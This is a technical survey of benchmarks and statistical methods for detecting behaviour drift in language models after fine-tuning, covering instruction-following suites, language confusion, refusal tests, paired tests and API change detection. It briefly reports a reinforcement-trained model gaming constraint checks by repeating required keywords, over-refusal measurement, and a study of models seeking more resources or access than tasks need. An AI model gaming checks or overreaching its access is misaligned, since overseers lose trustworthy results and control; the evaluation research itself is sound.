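In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that use 25 types of constraint a short program can verify. They added one to three constraints to each of a set of simple requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then edited every prompt by hand.

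One prompt asks for an essay on first names, entirely in lowercase, with exactly three paragraphs separated by two line breaks, the second starting with "Jasper". The prompt uses two of the 25 types, one for letter case and one that combines the number of paragraphs with a first word. A response can satisfy the prompt only if the program ignores case when it looks for "Jasper", so the example below assumes that it does.

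Suppose a model opens with "Sure, here it is:" and then writes three suitable paragraphs, with "jasper" in bold, so the raw text has asterisks around it. Under strict scoring, the response fails both the lowercase instruction, because the S in "Sure" is a capital, and the three-paragraph instruction, because the opening line counts as a fourth paragraph.

Loose scoring tries eight versions of the reply: the original and every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line. An instruction passes if any version satisfies it. Removing the first line leaves the reply all lowercase, and removing the asterisks as well makes its second paragraph start with "jasper", so both instructions now pass. The table gives the number of instructions that pass for this reply and four other possible ones.

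| Reply | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable essay without introduction or bold type | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Suitable essay with "Sure, here it is:" and a bold "jasper" | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| One lowercase sentence about first names | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Four one-line lowercase paragraphs, the second starting with "jasper" | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Three lowercase paragraphs about the weather, the second starting with "jasper" | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

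The fourth reply passes the loose test by mistake, because deleting its last line leaves three paragraphs. The fifth gets full marks because the program doesn't check whether the text is an essay or about first names. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that a model can write nonsense and pass, as long as it avoids commas or whatever else the prompt forbids.

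IFEval reports strict and loose scores at two levels. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that the model followed, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction. A reply that follows one of two instructions therefore scores 50% at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, the same answers scored 76.9% at the prompt level with strict scoring and 85.4% at the instruction level with loose scoring. A developer who compares a new strict prompt-level score with an old loose instruction-level score could see a drop even if the model's behavior hasn't changed.

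Recording both the strict and loose scores before and after fine-tuning helps show what changed. If the strict score falls and the loose one doesn't, the model has probably started adding introductions, closing remarks or bold type. If both fall, it has probably stopped following the instructions themselves.

IFEval is now too easy to separate the best models, and even some models with two billion parameters score above 80%. This is an advantage for detecting drift, since a model that starts with a high score has plenty of room to fall. However, IFEval's coverage is uneven. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) reports that only 31 of the 541 prompts require a reply in a language other than English.

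### Are high IFEval scores a sign of overfitting?

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models could follow constraints they were not trained on. It has 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or writing every Nth word in French. The researchers attached these to unpublished requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. After annotators checked that each constraint suited its request, 300 prompts remained. Programs grade the answers, with strict and loose scoring as in IFEval.

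Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. But they also deliberately chose difficult constraints, so the low scores reflect both overfitting and the difficulty of the constraints.

One of their training experiments separates the effects better. They trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but with different numbers. For example, the limit on the number of sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. This model consistently did worse on IFEval than one trained on the test's range, so part of what a model learns is tied to particular values.

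However, training on a few constraint types can evidently improve performance on others instead of causing overfitting, depending on the model. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their IFEval data, its score rose by 7 points on the remaining IFEval prompts and by 14 on IFBench, from 22.5% to 36.4%.

If a reference model was trained specifically on IFEval's constraints, later fine-tuning may erase that training while affecting its general ability to follow instructions less. The fall in its IFEval score would then overstate the loss to users. Running IFBench as well would help to distinguish this from a general decline, but less so for small models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 26.5% on IFBench, so it could not lose the 45 points that Shi and colleagues' models lost on IFEval.

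IFBench, which is scored by programs as IFEval is, also doesn't measure whether a reply does the task. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a Tülu 3 model with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for meeting constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares whole answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. In an extreme case, a model trained this way answered a word problem about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords over and over.

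### Rubrics and LLM judges

Several suites test whether a reply does the task, or has the right tone for its audience, by breaking each request into yes-or-no questions that an LLM judge answers. InFoBench has 500 instructions and 2,250 such questions. FollowBench, with 1,852 prompts, adds constraints to a request one at a time, which shows how many a model can follow before it fails.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to longer conversations. Experts wrote its 1,645 conversations and the criteria for judging replies. Of these conversations, 402 consist of a single request, 736 carry instructions over from earlier turns, and 507 test instructions in a system prompt. The last group is especially relevant to companies, which often use a system prompt to set the language or format of a product's replies. OpenAI's o3-mini checks each reply against the criteria one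 by one, and a reply passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5 had the highest average in the original tests, 77.9%.

The suite by He and colleagues includes only prompts on which an existing model had failed. This makes it demanding, but a prompt that the reference model already fails cannot show that fine-tuning made the model worse. This problem is worse in ComplexConstraints, by Mehta and colleagues, which has 75 public prompts for work such as scheduling and editing documents, with 1,559 criteria in total. In June 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of the tasks, and five of the 18 models listed scored below 5%.

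Under this scoring, a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. If a task has 20 criteria and the model meets each one independently with probability $p$, it passes with probability $p^{20}$. Lowering $p$ from 0.95 to 0.93 therefore cuts the pass rate from 36% to 23%. At $p=0.7$, the pass rate is already below 0.1%, so almost any further damage would be invisible. Developers of small models should therefore look at the share of criteria met, which can still fall.

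The judge is another source of error. Mehta and colleagues calibrate each criterion by grading a reply by hand and checking that the judge's verdict matches. They then edit the reply so that the correct verdict flips and check that the judge's verdict flips too. In one case the judge had counted "his heart" as alliteration, so they had to define alliteration more precisely.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing one judge with another shifted a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of models. Using the same judge before and after fine-tuning should remove much of this error, but it may not remove all of it, because earlier research found that LLM judges favour longer answers, and fine-tuning often shortens them. Asking the judge about one criterion at a time probably reduces this bias, but it is still worth checking some verdicts on short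 replies by hand.

ComplexIF has 1,245 tasks that programs check and 1,471 that rely on rubrics. The program-checked tasks spread up to three IFBench constraints over conversations of four to ten turns. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model solved it at least once in eight attempts, so contradictory instructions can't explain a failure. The best model, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the program-checked tasks. The number of constraints affected pass rates much more than the length of the conversation did. For most models, the pass rate with three constraints was only about a third of the rate with one.

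### Constraints on one part of a document

Each suite above mostly judges a reply as a whole. LIFT-Bench, developed at AI21 Labs (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026, *LIFT*), can apply a constraint to just one section. One of its 784 tasks asks for a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships with three headed sections. The history section must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times, while the other sections have their own rules.

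Programs check constraints such as keyword counts, and an LLM judge, Gemma-4-31b, decides whether each section covers the required content. If the required topic is ice hockey, for example, a reply full of keywords scores poorly if it says nothing about the sport. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and everything else for 90%.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 on tasks with an outline and 0.71 on tasks where every constraint applied to the whole text. Kimi K3 scored 0.95 and 0.84. The scores on outlined tasks are high enough for a drop after fine-tuning to be detectable, and the section-by-section results would show where it occurred. For instance, a fine-tuned model might still write in German when the whole reply has to be German, but miss the instruction when it applies to one section.

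The judge is the weak point, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human verdicts, where 1 would mean no false or missed positives. Small changes in the judged part of the score could therefore come from the judge's mistakes.

### Language

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko et al., 2024) introduces the Language Confusion Benchmark, the standard test for replies in the wrong language. The benchmark covers 15 languages. In 2,600 prompts, the user writes in one language and expects a reply in the same language. In another 4,500, the user asks in English for a reply in a different language.

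A language-identification program called fastText checks each line of a reply. If $R$ is the set of all replies and $E_L$ the set of replies with at least one line in a wrong language, the line-level pass rate is

$$\mathrm{LPR}=\frac{|R\setminus E_L|}{|R|}.$$

If 8 of 200 replies contain a line in the wrong language, the line-level pass rate is 96%. A separate word-level pass rate is the share of replies passing the line test that also contain no stray foreign words. This second rate can mislead on its own. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one entirely in Arabic, its word-level rate is 100%.

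Fine-tuning can change the line-level rate substantially. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) measured an average of 36.5% for Llama 3 8B on prompts that expect a reply in the prompt's language. A version with extra multilingual training reached 96.8%. In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues measured 98.9% for GPT-4o on these prompts and 92.4% on English prompts that asked for a reply in another language.

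Results for more recent models come from a different test, which counts characters from the wrong script. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports unwanted Latin letters in 0.67% of replies from GPT-5-Chat, 0.35% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.07% from Qwen3-235B. These rates can't be compared directly with the line-level pass rate.

The benchmark can miss language switches in a fine-tuned model's short replies. Marchisio and colleagues check only lines of more than four words, because FastText is unreliable on short texts. They also removed prompts that a single word or phrase could answer, along with requests for lists, code and data formats. If fine-tuning taught a model to answer Korean questions with three English words, the benchmark would apparently miss it. The tests also stopped each reply after 100 tokens, so they can't detect a language switch after that point.

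### Refusals

XSTest can show whether fine-tuning has made a model refuse more safe prompts or answer more unsafe ones. It has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as questions that use a violent word in a harmless sense. The Tülu 3 project used a classifier called WildGuard to identify refusals. Llama 3.1 8B correctly refused or answered 92.7% of the prompts, and the final Tülu 3 model of the same size 93.3%.

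A single accuracy score for safe and unsafe prompts can hide drift. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model refuses 25 more of the safe prompts and 25 more of the unsafe ones. It makes 25 new mistakes and corrects 25 old ones, so its accuracy is the same, but its refusal rate has risen by 10 points on safe prompts and 12.5 on unsafe ones. Evaluators need to report the two rates separately.

Averages over several refusal suites have a similar problem. Only two of the six suites in Tülu 3's safety score, XSTest and WildJailbreak, check whether a model answers harmless requests. Over the three stages of training, the smaller model's average fell from 93.1% to 87.2% and then 85.5%, while its XSTest score rose from 90.4% to 92.4% and then 93.3%. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the first version, which may have scored higher partly because it refused more often.

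OR-Bench tests for overrefusal with about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, including a subset of about 1,000 especially difficult ones. Lu and colleagues showed that refusal rates vary so much between collections of this kind that a model's rate is little evidence of drift unless it is compared with the reference model's rate on the same prompts. Both XSTest and OR-Bench are in English, so they would miss a change like the one Hawkins and colleagues found in Portuguese.

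| Suite | What it tests | Grader | Size | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25 types of explicit constraint | Program | 541 prompts | Whether the reply does the task |
| IFBench | 58 other types of constraint | Program | 300 prompts | The task itself; losses in models that start low |
| InFoBench | Requests split into yes-or-no questions | LLM judge | 500 instructions, 2,250 questions | Later turns and system prompts |
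| FollowBench | Constraints added one at a time | LLM judge | 1,852 prompts | Later turns and system prompts |
| AdvancedIF | Complex requests, long conversations, system prompts | LLM judge | 1,645 conversations | Easy instructions that models used to follow |
| ComplexConstraints | Professional tasks with many linked requirements | LLM judge | 75 prompts, 1,559 criteria | Losses in models that pass almost no tasks |
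| ComplexIF | Several constraints across a conversation | Program or LLM judge | 2,716 tasks | Everyday requests with few constraints |
| LIFT-Bench | Rules for single sections or a whole document | Program and LLM judge | 784 tasks | Short replies and ordinary conversation |
| Language Confusion Benchmark | Language of the reply | Language-identification program | 7,100 prompts | Very short lines, lists and code |
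| XSTest | Refusal of unsafe prompts, answers to safe ones | Classifier | 450 prompts | Other languages; opposite changes that cancel out |
| OR-Bench | Refusal of harmless prompts that sound harmful | Keyword search or LLM judge | About 80,000 prompts | Other languages; ordinary requests |

### What happens when nobody specifies

Most of these suites use prompts that explicitly specify the behavior they test, so they can't detect changes in what a model does when the prompt leaves that behavior unspecified. Among the suites in the table, the clearest test of a default is the part of the Language Confusion Benchmark in which the user writes in one language and expects a reply in that language without asking for it.

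Models' default behavior seems to change more between versions than their compliance with explicit instructions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three products, such as a requirement that a travel adviser remind users about visas. They wrote prompts that stated some requirements and left out others, then compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. When the prompt left out a requirement, compliance fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. One minor GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim.

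These were general updates by OpenAI and Meta, which change much more than narrow fine-tuning does, but the study still shows how much a test of explicit instructions can miss. It also found that models met unstated format requirements much more often than unstated conditional ones, such as a weather warning needed only for some trips. Conditional defaults are easy to leave out of a test because most prompts never trigger them.

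*OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English and found that only 45 specified a language for the reply. The paper then introduced 1,647 prompts for which human annotators agreed on the expected language. For example, a Korean request to edit an English draft calls for a reply in English, but a Korean question about an English text calls for one in Korean.

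Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose the expected language in 61% to 86% of the simpler cases and 58% to 68% of the harder ones. All five were nearly perfect when the prompt named the language, so a suite that tests only explicit language instructions would have missed these failures.

### Building a test of defaults from real traffic

Because defaults depend on the product, a company may have to write its own test. The natural source is its log of past requests, with personal data removed. Each test item should keep the system prompt and any earlier turns, since these often determine the language or format of the response. A random sample would contain mostly routine requests, so the team should add rarer ones, such as long documents or messages in less common languages.

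Many logged requests will already specify a format. To build ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues had a language model rewrite requests so that only the underlying task remained. The same technique would turn the logged requests into tests of the model's default format. Keeping both versions would be useful for checking whether the default has changed or the model has stopped following format instructions. If the model departs from its old format only when the request leaves the format open, a line in the system prompt may be enough to restore it.

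The team can then use programs to record the language of each reply, its length, and whether it contains headings, lists, tables or code. These measurements don't require correct answers, because the team is only checking whether their distribution has moved away from the reference model's. For requirements that depend on content, the team can draw up a list as Yang and colleagues did. They extracted requirements from existing prompts, asked a language model to imagine possible failures, and looked for mistakes in actual outputs. Human annotators then chose the requirements that mattered. An LLM judge checked those that a program could not, and it agreed with human verdicts on 95.6% of a sample.

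Some changes in defaults are harmless, so people should also say what they expect and how much a departure would bother them. Oh and colleagues used three levels: trivial, uncomfortable enough that the user would specify the language next time, and bad enough to reject the reply. They kept only prompts on which at least two annotators agreed. Disagreement is also informative because it suggests the product has no settled default for fine-tuning to break.

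Before fine-tuning starts, the team should run the reference model several times on every prompt and save the replies. It should also keep these prompts, and close variants of them, out of the training data, which is easy to overlook when both come from the same logs. The team can also divide the set in two, as Tülu 3 does with its tests, using one half to compare training runs and leaving the other unused until the team has chosen a version to release.

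## How can a real change be told from random variation?

A model's score on a test suite usually changes a little between runs, even if its weights stay the same. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's model Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed test items in one run and eight in the next, but it gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. If a developer had fine-tuned the model between the two runs, they might well have blamed the training for the seven changed verdicts.

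### Where the variation comes from

Models usually pick each token at random according to their predicted probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 40 hard mathematics and programming problems twice at a temperature of 0.7. The two attempts were both right or both wrong on only 31 of them.

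Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The answers differed because the server adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling, which causes the same kind of rounding differences that flipped some refusal verdicts. Software that kept the order constant made all 1,000 answers identical, but it took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test with a smaller model.

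Training adds variation too, as the Greek project and the refusal studies found when they repeated runs with different random seeds. Training several copies takes a lot of compute, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating this variation from how much the score changes from step to step within a single run.

LLM judges are also somewhat inconsistent. When Kaplan's judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the same answers twice on a seven-point scale, the ratings matched exactly 86% of the time, and this inconsistency made up only 8% of the variance in the comparisons. Replacing the judge is riskier, as the ComplexIF results showed. Here, Claude Opus 5's ratings were offset by 0.36 points from the first judge's. A commercial judge may also change without notice, so it is safest to save the reference model's answers and have one judge grade the old and new answers together.

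Even a stable judge distorts the size of a change. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relation between the true failure rate $R_M$ and the rate $R_J$ that the judge reports:

$$R_J=\mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,R_M$$

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers that it wrongly marks as failures. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a rise in the real failure rate from 10% to 20% appears as a rise in the measured rate from 13.5% to 22%. This assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models' answers, which may not hold if it favours longer answers and one model writes longer answers than the other.

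### Comparing the reference model with itself

An A/A run measures the total size of this variation. The developer runs the whole test twice on the reference model, treating one run as if it came from the fine-tuned model. Both runs use the same model, so any difference between their results is noise, and the typical size of that difference is the noise floor.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured changes in 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On one set of 180 prompts, which tested whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task required, two samples from the same model typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

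Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, repeated an identical run of Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions, and 1.3% of the answers switched between correct and incorrect. With different serving software, fewer processors or an older type of processor, between 2.4% and 2.8% flipped. The flips in each direction nearly cancelled out, so accuracy never moved by more than 0.14 points.

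The number of flips alone is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model has become less accurate. A compressed version of the same model flipped on 8.7% of questions with no loss of accuracy, while a compressed version of the 70-billion-weight Llama flipped on only 4.2% but lost 0.6 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain.

An A/A run must include the same sources of variation as the real comparison. Kaplan found that readings of an unmodified model differed by up to about three points between server instances, so two runs on one server can underestimate the noise. With LoRA, a developer can also load an adapter in which every entry of $B$ is zero. This leaves the weights mathematically unchanged, so any consistent difference points to a fault in the serving software.

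### Why pairing matters

Suppose a reference model and a fine-tuned model each answer the 541 IFEval prompts once, with these results.

| | Fine-tuned model passes | Fine-tuned model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model passes | 428 | 32 | 460 |
| Reference model fails | 16 | 65 | 81 |
| Total | 444 | 97 | 541 |

The pass rate has fallen from 85.0% to 82.1%. An ordinary comparison of two percentages, which treats them as results from two separate sets of prompts, gives the difference a standard error of 2.25 points and a p-value of about 0.19. This means that two equally good models would differ by at least this much in about 19% of such tests, so most people would conclude that there had been no real change.

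But both models answered the same prompts, so neither could have been unlucky enough to get a harder set. McNemar's test takes advantage of this by looking only at the flips. If fine-tuning had not changed the overall pass rate, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ flips from pass to fail and $c$ from fail to pass, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(32-16)^2}{48}=5.33,$$

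which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.03. The same answers that looked like noise in the unpaired comparison are now fairly good evidence of a decline.

The gain from pairing is largest when the two models agree on most prompts. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when accuracy is near 50% and 10% of answers change between right and wrong, the unpaired method overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. They use a one-sided test because they only want to detect losses. A two-sided test makes more sense for collateral drift, since an unexpected improvement is also a change.

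They also recommend removing prompts that never flip, since these add nothing to this test and take time to run. They ran a model ten times with slight randomness on 12,032 questions and dropped those whose verdict never changed. The remaining questions still captured more than 85% of the flips that compression caused. Removing prompts this way is riskier for fine-tuning. Compression mostly disturbs borderline cases, but fine-tuning can wipe out a behaviour that the reference model always showed, and the trimmed suite would no longer contain the prompts that test for it.

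The constructed example also involved some luck. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The paired standard error here is 1.27 points, so the minimum detectable drift is about 3.6 points. A test of this size would detect a true loss of three points only about two times in three. Halving the minimum detectable drift requires four times as many prompts.

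### Several answers to each prompt

McNemar's test is still valid with random sampling, but the sampling adds flips in both directions, which make a real loss harder to detect. If the same net loss of 16 came from 100 flips, 58 one way and 42 the other, the statistic would drop to 2.56 and the p-value would rise to 0.11.

The obvious remedy is to sample several answers to each prompt, but these are easy to analyse wrongly. For example, if five answers per prompt produce 160 flips from pass to fail and 80 the other way, McNemar's formula gives a statistic of 26.7 and a p-value below one in a million. This calculation wrongly treats five answers to one prompt as answers to five different prompts. If each model always repeated its own answer to a given prompt, the extra samples would add no information, yet the statistic would be five times as large as with one answer per prompt.

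*Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) had a similar problem because each of its 100 tasks appeared under five conditions. The researchers ran McNemar's test on all 500 pairs, but acknowledged that the pairs were not independent and also reported how many tasks improved and how many got worse.

A better method is to calculate each prompt's pass rate before and after fine-tuning and analyse the 541 differences. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which compares scores on English test items with scores on their translations, uses a test for such differences. A program randomly keeps or flips the sign of each difference, repeats this 20,000 times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the real one. If the count is very low, chance is an unlikely explanation for the real average.

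With $n$ prompts and $k$ answers to each from both models, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{k}\right)}.$$

The first variance reflects how much the effect of fine-tuning differs between prompts, and the second reflects the randomness of the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise.

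An A/A run, which compares the reference model with itself, helps to separate $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ from $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$. If the model flips on 30 of the 541 prompts, then $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ is about 30/541, or 0.055, assuming that the fine-tuned model is equally random. That leaves 0.032 for $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$. Five answers per prompt would then cut the standard error from 1.27 points to 0.90, and if the average loss stayed at three points, the p-value would fall to about 0.001. Getting the standard error below 0.77 points would require more prompts, however many times each one was repeated.

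### Rare failures and many metrics

A model may show no failures of some kind, such as replies in the wrong language, on a test suite and still fail that way occasionally. If the failure occurs with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p\approx3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 541 clean results, the true rate could still be about 0.55%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean results. Running the same 541 prompts six times would not be enough, because the repeats are not independent.

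Changes in rare behaviours are even harder to establish. Kaplan asks how to interpret a report that misalignment rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. On 541 prompts, that would be two failures before and five after. If all seven were on different prompts, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.45. The smallest change that would be significant at the 5% level is six prompts changing in one direction and none in the other.

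Testing many behaviours, by contrast, makes false alarms likely. If nothing has changed and a developer runs 40 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{40}$, or 87%. Holm's method reduces this to at most 5%. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/40, the second with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Only the results before that point count as significant. The p-value of 0.02 from the IFEval example would not be significant as one of 40 results unless many of the others were much smaller.

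A developer who tests for many changes at once may prefer to tolerate a few false alarms. *Lost in Translation* tests 70 combinations of model and language and controls the false discovery rate, so that on average no more than 5% of the reported changes are false. This approach misses fewer real changes than Holm's method.

Combining all benchmarks into one score avoids multiple tests but can hide a change confined to a few of them. Kübler and colleagues found that one compressed model's accuracy had fallen by 0.11 points across all benchmarks combined, with a p-value of 0.21. They then compared the most striking drop on any single benchmark with simulations of how large the most striking drop would be by chance. This test gave a p-value of 0.014 because the loss was concentrated in some of the benchmarks.

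Kaplan also saw an overall score stay the same while individual behaviours changed. He tested seven behaviours in a preliminary run and chose the two with the clearest shifts for the main study. He wrote new questions for them, a sensible precaution because the largest of several noisy results tend to be overestimates. On the new questions, the main effect shrank from about 18 points to 12.

### Showing that nothing important changed

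A non-significant result doesn't show that fine-tuning did no harm, which is usually what a developer hopes to show. A very small test would almost never find a significant difference, however bad the damage. Equivalence testing instead assumes there is a meaningful change until the data rule one out. The developer first decides how large a change would matter, say five points in either direction, and then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within those limits.

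The two kinds of test can give any combination of results, as these variations on the IFEval example show.

| Test | Loss (points) | 90% interval | Significant change? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, flips 6 and 3 | 3.0 | −1.9 to 7.9 | No | No |
| 541 prompts, flips 32 and 16 | 3.0 | 0.9 to 5.1 | Yes | No |
| 541 prompts, five answers each | 3.0 | 1.5 to 4.4 | Yes | Yes |
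| 541 prompts, flips 24 and 24 | 0.0 | −2.1 to 2.1 | No | Yes |

In the first row, the developer has learned very little. In the third, the change is real but smaller than the limit the developer set.

Someone who picks the limits after seeing the results can make almost any result count as equivalence. In his study of faster ways to run models, Kaplan fixed a limit of 0.3 rating points in advance. A version of Qwen2.5-7B with four-bit weights passed, and versions with three-bit weights did not. In the drift study, he used five percentage points as a reference but states that he hadn't fixed it before taking the measurements.

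A finding of equivalence also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores on the self-interest questions differed by 1.2 points, and the 95% interval lay well within five points of zero. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. A company that tested the model with reasoning on and then disabled it to save money would have missed this gap.

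### Detecting a change from one token

Log-probability tracking is far cheaper than the comparisons described so far because it compares the model's probabilities for a single token rather than graded answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues designed it to detect whether a commercial service had quietly changed a model (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025).

The program sends the one-letter prompt "x" and requests one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Services that provide these return between 5 and 20. The values fluctuate slightly from request to request, so the program repeats the request $N$ times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one response, the program fills in the lowest value from that response. It then averages each token's values within each period and calculates

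$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s averages in the two periods. If one token's average moves from −0.52 to −0.55 and another's from −1.10 to −1.00, $S$ is 0.065.

A permutation test shows whether the observed $S$ is unusually large. The program mixes the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates $S$. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the observed one.

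A single token can reveal a change because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so fine-tuning shifts the probabilities even for a meaningless prompt. Researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open models, with ten responses on each side of every comparison. The method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning on one example. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year. Repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions instead would cost $332 and was slightly less accurate.

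LoRA was harder to detect than full fine-tuning. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a single step of full fine-tuning, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move them about as far. But the researchers used the same tiny learning rate, $10^{-6}$, for both methods. Kaplan's LoRA training used a rate 40 times higher, so real LoRA runs may often be easier to detect than these results suggest.

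Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses where providers offer particular models) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, although one said it made changes regularly.

The method detects a change but doesn't identify its cause, because new weights, a different system prompt and new server hardware can all produce the same signal. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, which probably meant a superficial change in how the service split text into tokens. The size of $S$ also doesn't show whether users would notice the change.

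This makes the method nearly useless for judging a deliberate fine-tuning run, since the developer already knows that the weights have changed. It is more useful for checking that the reference model or the judge hasn't changed between measurements, but only if the service provides log-probabilities. The researchers found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by searching for prompts on which the two most likely next tokens have almost the same probability. At a temperature near zero, even a tiny change in the weights can then change which token the model outputs.

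### Monitoring over time

Repeating any of these tests increases the chance of a false alarm. A daily test at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. For this reason, the monitoring of the 189 endpoints used a very strict rule, which required $S$ to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Change-point detection deals with the problem more systematically. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes an alarm that sounds when a running statistic first crosses a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. A classic version, called CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

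$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-a).$$

Here $Z_t$ is today's score and $a$ is a level slightly above normal. If a model normally refuses 2% of requests and $a$ is 3%, $W$ stays near zero. If refusals rise to 5%, $W$ grows by about two percentage points a day and passes a threshold of eight on the fifth day, even if no single day looks alarming.

A change seen in live traffic may come from the users instead of the model. Xie points out that the mix of prompts shifts over time, and a news event could easily lead users to spend a week asking questions that the model has always refused. Running the same fixed prompts every day rules out this explanation.

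### A real change with the wrong label

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions, while rerunning the same version changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. There is little doubt that the models had changed, but statistical tests can't show whether a score measures what its name suggests.

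The results for programming were more misleading. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put triple quotation marks around its code, a common way of displaying code in chat windows, but the marks stop the code from running. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a widely read reply, objected that the first version of the study hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. For a revised version, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, tested the code again and found that the success rate had risen from 52% to 70%.

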